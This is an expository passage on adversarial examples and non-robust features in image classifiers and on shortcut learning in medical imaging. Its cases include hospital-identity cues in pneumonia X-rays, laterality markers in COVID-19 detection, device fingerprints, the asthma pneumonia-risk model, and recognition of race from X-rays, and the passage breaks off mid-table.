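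Engstrom and colleagues accept that features pass from one network to the other, but reply that this supports their case, because the second network could not do well unless those features were predictive. The reply is sound, but Wallace's experiment does not show whether people can see the features, as they can see a green background. The fixed-label experiment is more informative on this point. A rule determines each label from the true class, so the labels carry no information about the first network, and anything useful the second network learns from the first must come through the alterations.

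### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

Even if some alterations contain useful patterns, others may not. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to make alterations that fool one network and no others. Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task, then adjusted each photograph to make the attacked network choose the target class while the other ten still gave the true one. In symbols, the method lowers

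loss of the attacked network on the target class + average loss of the other ten on the true class.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each class the label of the next class on the list. The table compares the usual alterations with the new ones, under the same limit on how much any pixel value could change.

| | Usual alterations | Nakkiran's alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
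| Fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on them gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on them gives the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last row counts answers that follow the misleading visible features. With Nakkiran's alterations, the network learned almost nothing but these features. Even with the usual alterations, it followed them more often than the faint ones. When Nakkiran limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to each value, 33.2% of answers were correct and 27.3% followed the visible features. Engstrom and colleagues report that their own networks favoured the faint patterns. Which features a network favours when the two conflict seems to depend on how researchers make the alterations.

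Nakkiran also trained a fragile network on data with no faint pattern to exploit. The pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9. A network trained until it memorised the wrong labels failed on nearly every test picture after a change of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

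Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated what share do by training four more copies of an attacked network from different random starts. For each successful alteration, they measured how much the four copies' combined answer changed and divided this by the typical difference between real photographs of the two classes. A score near 1 means the alteration affects the other networks about as much as swapping in a real photograph of the target class. A score near 0 means it exploits a quirk of one network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

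| Largest change, in steps out of 255 | Attacked network still right | Successful alterations scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest alterations mostly exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly exploit patterns that the other copies also use. Alterations that exploit quirks are also easier to disrupt. After Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures, 95.1% of the usual alterations still produced the target class, but 85.7% of the pictures altered by Nakkiran's method went back to their true class. The boundary between quirks and shared patterns is probably gradual, and the cutoff of 0.1 is a convenience. All five networks had the same design and training photographs, so their agreement does not prove that a pattern belongs to the objects in the pictures.

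Crawford and colleagues also repeated both relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10. They got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones, but only 11.3% and 7.8% with Nakkiran's kind of alteration. These results show that ordinary photographs contain useful non-robust features and that some adversarial examples don't use them. Researchers still disagree about why networks are so sensitive to these features and whether they should be called features of the objects.

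### Too many features for the space

One explanation for the sensitivity starts from how a network stores features. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, one per artificial neuron, and a feature can correspond to a direction in the space of all such lists. With n neurons there is room for n directions at right angles to each other. Superposition is the name for what happens when a network represents more than n features, so that some directions must overlap. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ, it then adds

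aᵢ × (overlap between the directions of i and j)

to the reading for feature j. Usually only a few features are active at once, and the interference is small enough for the network to suppress. An adversary, however, can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with "bird" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 to "bird", although no single feature contributes more than 0.005.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 neurons. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Conversely, adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs with the correct answers, reduced the packing.

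The evidence from a full-sized image network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate overlapping features, and found that they reproduced the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones. In the last stage of an ordinary network, attacked photographs activated about 351 of the separated features on average, compared with 126 for untouched ones. Both results fit the theory, but nobody can yet adjust superposition in a real network and measure how its vulnerability changes, so Gorton and Lewis cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition explains. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects superposition to vulnerability, using small artificial models and public data sets.

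Superposition adds to the explanation that Ilyas and colleagues gave. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from mislabelled, altered photographs because the alterations combine pieces of many useful features. Those pieces must still predict the labels of untouched photographs, or the new network would fail when tested on them. Superposition mainly explains why the alterations look like noise to people, since they activate many features that are connected only by their overlap with the target.

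Some evidence suggests that the weakness is not confined to neural networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026), Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues altered photographs to fool a neural network, then tested other classifiers on them. These classifiers rely on an engineer-designed feature, the count of edge directions in small squares of the picture. Their accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original level. Most of them were not neural networks, so superposition is an unlikely reason for their failures. But the classifiers were inaccurate even on unaltered photographs, with the four conventional ones scoring between 23% and 41%, and a crude one-step attack reduced accuracy more than a refined one did, so the alterations may simply have damaged the edges.

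### Whether the patterns are features of the objects

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should be useful under more than one method of training. They made one set of pictures that preserved only robust features and another that preserved only non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set with labels, and also by three methods that need no labels:

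- contrastive learning, where the network learns to give similar outputs for different versions of one picture;
- masked image modelling, where it fills in hidden patches;
- diffusion, where it removes noise that the researchers have added.

Finally, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary photographs. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 when the network was trained with labels but 0.141 when it was trained by diffusion, while robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four training methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

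The figures show that methods without labels are bad at detecting faint patterns, but they don't show that the objects lack those patterns. A network trained to fill in missing patches of an image reduces its error mainly by getting large, visible things right. Detecting a pattern only a few brightness steps deep reduces that error very little, but it helps more when the network is trained to predict a label that the pattern is linked to.

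Li and colleagues also report that networks trained on the supposedly robust pictures were fragile. Crawford and colleagues found the same. Their network trained on such pictures was right 2.0% of the time under changes of up to eight steps, compared with 61.6% for one that had undergone adversarial training. Their explanation is that the fragile network had apparently found faint patterns in pictures that were meant to have none. New pictures they generated from the network's features resembled the non-robust set.

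Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many faint, non-robust features respond to small pieces of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on altered photographs with fixed wrong labels, then tested them on pictures rebuilt to preserve only robust features. The networks should have done no better than guessing if they had relied on unrelated quirks of the data. They scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on the nine groups of animals, about twice the rate of guessing, but only 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected by chance.

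Crawford and colleagues' finding makes this test harder to interpret, because the rebuilt pictures may have contained faint patterns too. But they take it as further evidence that the two kinds of feature are intertwined. If Springer and colleagues are right, some features that seem imperceptible are parts of things that already have names.

### Faint patterns in practice

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks that could learn only from the alterations reached 81.62% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%. These are balanced accuracies, which average the results for each class so that common classes do not dominate. The researchers chose target classes at random, so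 leaked visible features may explain some of this accuracy. They also shrank every image to 32 pixels square, so signs that a doctor would see at full size could have become faint.

To find out how features that people cannot perceive contribute, researchers compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both kinds of network on the original images and on copies with distortions such as blur, noise and changes in contrast.

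| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides, distorted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, distorted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The ordinary networks did better than the adversarially trained ones on clean images but much worse on distorted ones. For pneumonia, however, the adversarially trained network had no advantage on distorted images. Networks can learn to cope with blur and noise if their training images include them. Mouton and colleagues did not try this, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

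Faint patterns can mislead a network even in unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On 10.00% of the photographs, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.28%, only the adversarially trained one was. This suggests that faint patterns help more often than they harm, although any two networks will disagree about some photographs.

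Zhang and colleagues then removed fine detail from the 4.28%, and the ordinary network got up to 31.8% of them right. Almost any change would have produced some of that improvement, because they had selected photographs that the network got wrong. In a more telling experiment, they moved the fine detail from one of these photographs onto another, and the network repeated the wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. The detail misled the network only in combination with the rest of its own picture. A feature like this would be hard to name even with perfect eyesight, because nobody could isolate it to show someone else.

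### Signal, noise or artefact

A pattern that predicts labels in new photographs is not random noise, but it may come from the recording rather than the object. Buckner calls patterns that come from the recording artefacts, and gives lens flare as an example. Flare is a good guide to where the sun is, but the lens partly produces it. A pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact, however. Some birds have an extra kind of colour-detecting cell and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people, and those contrasts belong to the feathers.

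Buckner proposes three ways to tell the difference: find out what produces the pattern, check whether it appears under different methods, and see whether changing it changes anything else. Lens flare is easy to classify because a lens hood removes it without changing the sun.

It is harder to tell whether the faint patterns that mark a dog in CIFAR-10 come from the dog or from the way the picture was made. Ilyas and colleagues trained five different designs of network on their fixed-label photographs. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original alterations, so the patterns are not a quirk of one design. But all five learned from the same photographs. If a camera, a file format or the shrinking to 32 pixels left a mark that was more common in pictures of dogs, every design could learn it. Editing the photograph does not settle the question either, because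 it changes the network's answer without changing the dog. A better test would be to photograph the same animals with several cameras and see whether the pattern depends on the animal or the camera.

Buckner points out that whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on what people want from it. Lens flare, for example, is a good way to find the sun for someone who always uses the same lens. Scientists who want to control what they study need more than accurate predictions. Buckner's example is protein folding, where networks may predict a protein's shape from complicated patterns spread along the whole molecule. If scientists could use those patterns to produce a shape they chose in advance, that would be strong evidence that the patterns are more than artefacts.

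The camera test would be fairly simple for the retina. Researchers could photograph the same patients with several makes of camera and check whether a network gives each eye the same score with every camera.

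## Correlated, causal and stable features

If a network's prediction of a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye changed with the camera, the network would be using features of the camera as well as the eye. Its predictions could still be right at a clinic that photographed most of its male patients with one camera, as long as the clinic kept doing so. How far people can rely on a correlation therefore depends on what produces it.

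### Four links between a feature and an outcome

A causal diagram describes what produces a correlation. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change how likely B is. A feature can predict an outcome through any of the links below.

| Link | Diagram | Medical example | What could break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature causes the outcome | feature → outcome | Cancer makes a patient with pneumonia more likely to die | Better treatment |
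| The outcome causes the feature | outcome → feature | Pneumonia leaves a white patch on a chest X-ray | Doctors X-ray patients before the patch forms |
| Something else causes both | feature ← common cause → outcome | Very frail patients have X-rays in bed from a portable scanner and are also more likely to have pneumonia | The hospital starts using portable scanners for everyone |
| Someone selected the cases by both | feature → in the data ← outcome | A data set takes sick patients from journals, which print arrows on their pictures, and healthy ones from an archive, which does not | People use the model on cases gathered in another way |

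"The feature causes the outcome" is shorthand for "what the feature measures causes the outcome", since a number computed from an image never causes a disease. A feature can also be linked to an outcome in more than one way. For example, pneumonia may make a patient too ill to walk to the X-ray room, so the use of a portable scanner can be partly an effect of the disease.

Selection is the least intuitive link because it can create a correlation between unrelated things. Suppose 10% of people have a broken leg, 10% have pneumonia, and neither condition affects the other. Of 1,000 people, 10 have both, 90 have only a broken leg and 90 have only pneumonia. A hospital admits only these 190 people. Among its 100 patients with broken legs, 10 have pneumonia, but all 90 of its other patients do. A model trained on the hospital's records would learn that a patient without a broken leg has pneumonia,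 which is true of every patient in the records but useless anywhere else.

### Effects of disease can be good predictors

It might seem safest to let a model use only features that cause the outcome, but this would rule out most of medical diagnosis. Fever, a cough and a white patch on an X-ray are all effects of pneumonia. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, describe shortcuts as correlations that are "not causally related to the target task", which leaves room for effects as well as causes. In their causal diagram the arrows run from the disease to the image, so a network that diagnoses from images predicts against the direction of the arrows. The shortcut in their diagram takes a longer route, such as

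disease ← frailty → portable scanner → image.

Here the scanner's traces in the image carry information about the disease only because frail patients tend to have both.

For prediction, what usually matters is whether a feature is stable, meaning that its relation to the outcome stays the same wherever and whenever people use the model. With an effect of disease, the part of the relation most likely to stay the same is how often the sign appears in sick people and how often in healthy people. The chance that a patient with the sign is sick can still vary, because it also depends on how common the disease is. Bayes' rule separates the two parts if we write probabilities as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

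log-odds after seeing the sign = log-odds before + ln(share of sick people with the sign / share of healthy people with the sign).

Suppose 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people have the sign. Seeing it adds ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, to the log-odds of disease at every hospital. Where half the patients are sick, the log-odds start at 0 and the sign raises the chance of disease to 80%. Where 1% are sick, they start at −4.60 and the sign raises the chance to 3.9%. A model that uses a stable sign can therefore rank patients equally well in both places, but somebody has to adjust its probabilities for each hospital's disease rate.

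Stability also depends on what people use the model for. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) includes chest drains among its examples of shortcuts in medical imaging. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so it is an effect of the disease:

collapsed lung → diagnosis → chest drain → image.

The link between chest drains and collapsed lungs is stable across hospitals but not across stages of care. Doctors insert drains after diagnosis in much the same way at every hospital, so a network that detects drains might pass a test at a new hospital. But an emergency department needs to find collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet, and those patients have no drain.

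### A lung sign and a scanner mark

An invented example shows why ordinary training can prefer an unstable feature. A network has to tell sick patients from healthy ones at hospital A, and it can use two features of each X-ray. A sign in the lung matches the correct label 80% of the time at every hospital. A mark left by the scanner matches the label 95% of the time at hospital A, which X-rays most of its sick patients on one machine. Hospital B assigns patients to machines at random, so the mark matches the label 50% of the time there. Half the patients at each hospital are sick, and the two features' errors are independent.

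Let s be +1 if the lung sign points to disease and −1 if it points to health, and define m in the same way for the mark. Since half the patients are sick, the log-odds start at 0. The lung sign moves them by ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and the mark moves them by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Because the errors are independent, the two can be added:

log-odds of disease at A = 1.39 · s + 2.94 · m.

The best classifier for hospital A answers "sick" whenever this total is above zero.

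| Lung sign points to | Mark points to | Log-odds at A | Chance of disease at A | Chance of disease at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | Sick | 4.33 | 98.7% | 80% |
| Healthy | Sick | 1.56 | 82.6% | 20% |
| Sick | Healthy | −1.56 | 17.4% | 80% |
| Healthy | Healthy | −4.33 | 1.3% | 20% |

The classifier's answer always follows the mark, because the mark's weight of 2.94 exceeds the lung sign's 1.39. The classifier is therefore right 95% of the time at A and 50% of the time at B. A classifier that used only the lung sign would be right 80% of the time at both. Training at A would not produce that classifier, because ignoring the mark would lower accuracy by 15 percentage points on every test run there.

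The lung sign still affects how the classifier ranks patients. The classifier's AUC falls from 0.98 at hospital A to 0.65 at hospital B, while the lung sign alone has an AUC of 0.80 at both. A network can therefore have an AUC somewhat above 0.5 at a new hospital even if its yes-or-no answers come entirely from a shortcut.

Adding enough data from B helps if the network cannot identify which hospital an X-ray came from. If half the training cases came from each hospital, the mark would match the label 72.5% of the time overall and contribute only 0.97 in log-odds, so the best classifier would follow the lung sign. If more than two-thirds of the cases came from A, it would follow the mark again. But if the network can identify the hospital, it will do better in testing by following the mark at A and the lung sign at B, and nothing in its training determines which of them it will follow at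 hospital C.

### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

Neural networks can identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from almost perfectly. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained to identify the source was right for 99.95% of the NIH's test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image revealed the source, but other parts of the image were also enough. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

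Pneumonia's share of the X-rays was also far higher at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). Some of this difference was real, since most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling also contributed, because the software used on Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

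The researchers then trained networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on patients whose images they had kept out of training. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training data | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at the NIH | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

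The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two parts separately. This can happen because the AUC compares pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined set, the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one was at the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, which had an AUC of 0.861.

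In Indiana, where knowing the source could not help, the AUC was 0.815, well below 0.931 but higher than that of either network trained on a single source. Pooling the data may well have improved the network, but believing the score on the combined test would have been a mistake. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

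A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the difference in disease rates was responsible. Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but they varied how those cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
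|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the combined test as the split became more unequal. In Indiana it did no better and apparently somewhat worse, though with 39 cases some of that decline could be chance.

The problem can also occur within a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients with 100% accuracy on portable X-rays, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one kind of image with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

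### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease from chest X-rays. They had often taken their positive and negative cases from entirely different sources. As in the diagram for selection, the source and the disease together determined which images entered the data, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate the problem, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such data let a system learn to recognise data sets instead of disease.

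DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a data set of this kind. Its 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of journal figures and website images, and its 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. The researchers trained networks in the same way as the earlier teams and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The same thing happened when they trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the first data set, although the Spanish images all came from one region. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, in different years.

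DeGrave and colleagues tested some other explanations. They tried two simpler models, in case large networks were especially prone to learning shortcuts, and their performance fell as much. They also checked whether the Spanish positives were harder to detect, since a patient can test positive for the virus and still have a normal X-ray. The gap remained when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

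To find out what the networks were using, the researchers edited the images. Hospitals mark X-rays with a letter or token to distinguish left from right, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 random swaps of patches of the same size had as strong an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. The researchers made these edits to only a few images, so the results show that the networks could respond strongly to markers and posture, but not how often these determined the prediction.

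The networks probably also used some real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive, and it clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, as well as changing the markers and the edges of the picture.

Even the performance that the networks retained in the new hospitals may not have come entirely from features of the lungs. Differences in patient positioning appeared in both the American and the Spanish data, and networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could improve its predictions by detecting sex, without detecting any disease. An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at the new site.

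Other work suggests that shortcuts depend on how people assembled the data. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on images from sources used in training and poor accuracy on images from other sources. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative images. These networks found both differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists had put together, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. That is encouraging about sharpness and contrast, but it is not evidence about markers or posture.

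### Two scanners of the same model

Teams that avoid mixing journals with hospital archives may still assume that two scanners of the same model are interchangeable. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging is a newer technique that sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound the tissue gives off. They had calf images from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. All the images came from two devices of the same model.

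Each device left traces in its images, such as streaks from broken sensors and rings from electrical noise. After Bender and colleagues corrected for as many of these as they could, the two devices' images looked more alike, but a network could still tell them apart with an AUC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 when given only a square of tissue 3 millimetres wide, about 1% of the image.

The researchers then trained networks to detect the disease on sets of 96 people, changing only how strongly the device was correlated with the diagnosis. They measured this with a correlation φ (phi), which is 0 if both devices scanned equal shares of sick people and −1 if one device scanned only healthy people and the other only sick people. At φ = −0.5, for example, 36 of the 48 people on device 1 were healthy and 36 of the 48 on device 2 were sick, so guessing the diagnosis from the device alone would be right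 75% of the time. The researchers tested the networks on 64 people, whom they weighted differently to represent each correlation. The AUCs below are from Bender and colleagues' supplement.

| φ in training | Test at φ = −1 | Test at φ = −0.5 | Test at φ = 0 | Test at φ = 0.5 | Test at φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
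| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Suppose all of a team's data, including its test images, have a correlation of −0.5. The network trained on those data would score 0.82 and one trained on balanced data would score 0.76, so the team would probably pick the biased one. Where the device is unrelated to the disease, the biased network scores 0.68 and the balanced one 0.77. With 64 test patients, neither difference is certain by itself. But the AUC falls steadily from left to right for all three networks trained on unbalanced data and stays almost level for the balanced one, which is hard to attribute to chance.

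The balanced network had access to the same device traces as the others, but its performance did not visibly suffer. Bender and colleagues therefore distinguish how easily a network can detect a trace from how well the trace predicts the label in the training data. Their corrections made the traces fainter, but only balancing the data removed the bias. Small studies can also become unbalanced by accident. If a study assigned 30 people to two devices at random, a correlation between device and label of at least 0.25 in either direction would arise roughly one time in six.

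The two devices were different versions of the same model, one with newer laser shielding, so two devices of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

### Knees and beer

A network can predict something from an image even when nobody thinks the image shows it. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the networks did better than chance. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 commentary, describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate and argues that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding.

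The task is less impossible than it sounds. If men drink more beer than women and have larger knees, a knee X-ray contains some information about beer:

beer ← sex → size of the knee → image.

A model could also predict diet from differences in clinics' equipment if those clinics served populations with different diets. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the problem goes beyond clues to race or gender, and that the network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Any of these clues could make predictions more accurate than chance, even if drinking beer left no mark on the knee. Hill and colleagues warn that shortcuts make it trivial to build surprisingly accurate models whose predictions make no sense on their face.

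The error is easy to see here because the conclusion about beer is absurd. If the researchers had trained the network to predict future heart attacks instead, the same mixture of clues might have looked like a medical discovery.

### Forecasting and acting

Even a correct and stable correlation can lead to a harmful decision. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in the United States that used machine learning to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

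The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. There were two routes from asthma to survival:

asthma → more dangerous pneumonia → death

asthma → intensive care → survival.

The second route outweighed the first in the records. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them the treatment that kept their risk low.

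Some invented figures show how far apart a forecast and a good decision can be.

| Patients | Die with the usual care | Would die if sent home | Benefit of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Without asthma | 11% | 13% | 2 points |

A model trained on hospital records learns the first column of percentages. An insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care needs exactly those figures. A doctor with one free bed needs the last column, which is

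benefit = chance of death if sent home − chance of death if admitted.

The two columns rank the patients in opposite orders. Sending 100 asthmatic patients home because of the forecast would raise the expected number of deaths from 5 to 25. Caruana (2022) makes the same distinction in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

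Testing on more records would not reveal the danger, because the patients with asthma in the held-back records also received intensive care. Testing at another hospital would not reveal it either if doctors there treated asthma the same way. The correlation holds until somebody acts on it by changing that treatment.

The project chose logistic regression for its trial, although it was less accurate than the neural networks and had also learned that asthma lowered risk. Its users could see the weight on asthma and change it. The project's members could have repaired the neural networks too, for example by leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns they did not know about. For instance, pregnant women might also have survived more often because they received more aggressive care.

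Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable but more flexible model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus some terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

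Editing a dangerous term out of such a model does not supply the right one. The records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care, so someone has to estimate the right weight on asthma from medical knowledge or other studies. Deleting asthma from the data before training could be worse, because related features such as wheezing might then pick up part of its effect, where nobody would think to look. Caruana advises leaving suspect features in during training and editing them afterwards.

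A feature can also predict a disease because the disease causes it. A white patch on an X-ray is excellent evidence of pneumonia, but erasing it from the image would not treat the patient. Doctors can use a disease's effects to diagnose it, but to choose a treatment they need to know what the treatment would change.

### Shortcuts with names and stable features without them

Whether experts can name a feature and whether the feature is stable are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

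| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can name it | The white patch that pneumonia leaves in the lung | The style of the left and right markers on an X-ray |
| Experts cannot name it | Much of what distinguishes men's retinas from women's | What remained of the device traces after Bender and colleagues' corrections |

Many of the shortcuts in this section are easy to name. Anyone can learn to recognise a metal token, a chest drain or an arrow printed on a journal figure, and asthma had its own column in the pneumonia records. Being able to name these features made it easier for people who already suspected a problem to check for it, but did not make the features reliable.

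The best evidence that a feature can be stable without having a name comes from retinal photographs. Korot and colleagues' network was almost as accurate on photographs of Moorfields patients without damage at or near the fovea as on photographs from its original source, although the researchers could not say which features it used. It did much worse on eyes with such damage. The researchers could therefore tell that the features were stable for some patients but not others, even without naming them. Chick sexers had likewise sorted millions of birds correctly before Biederman and Shiffrar wrote down what to look for.

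People can check a feature by eye only after somebody has found it. Ben Ahmed and colleagues call a feature confounding if a person would clearly rule it out, a definition that works well for a printed arrow. But nobody could rule out the traces left in a 3-millimetre square of corrected tissue, because nobody knew what they looked like. Bender and colleagues still exposed the problem by changing how often each device scanned sick people and measuring the effect on the AUC.

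## Information about social groups hidden in medical images

Unlike the device traces that Bender and colleagues found, which were unrelated to the patients, some hidden patterns in medical images reveal a patient's race or type of health insurance. A network that relies on these patterns may diagnose some groups less well than others, and doctors looking at the same images may not notice.

The best-known evidence is *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2022), which showed that ordinary networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays and scans. Radiologists had widely thought this almost impossible.

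### Recognising race across hospitals and body parts

The researchers treated race as a social category and used patients' self-reported race. Their main data were three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. They trained a network on each collection to distinguish Asian, Black and White patients, then tested it on new patients from the same collection and on the other two collections. They had too few Asian patients for other kinds of image, so those networks distinguished only Black and White patients.

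| Images | Patients in the training source | AUC, same source | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 53,073 to 90,518 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 997 | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 691 | 0.87 | – |
| Mammograms | 27,160 | 0.81 | – |

The figure for hands is uncertain, since the paper also gives it as 0.91. The chest X-ray results are much more certain because they held up at hospitals that had supplied no training data, so a quirk of one hospital cannot explain them. But all the hospitals were American, so the results could still reflect a difference in how American hospitals treat or image patients of different races.

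### The search for the feature

Gichoya and colleagues first trained simple models to predict race using only facts about patients that might differ between racial groups. They then compared the results with those of the networks that used images.

| Information given to the model | AUC from this information | AUC from images | Share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
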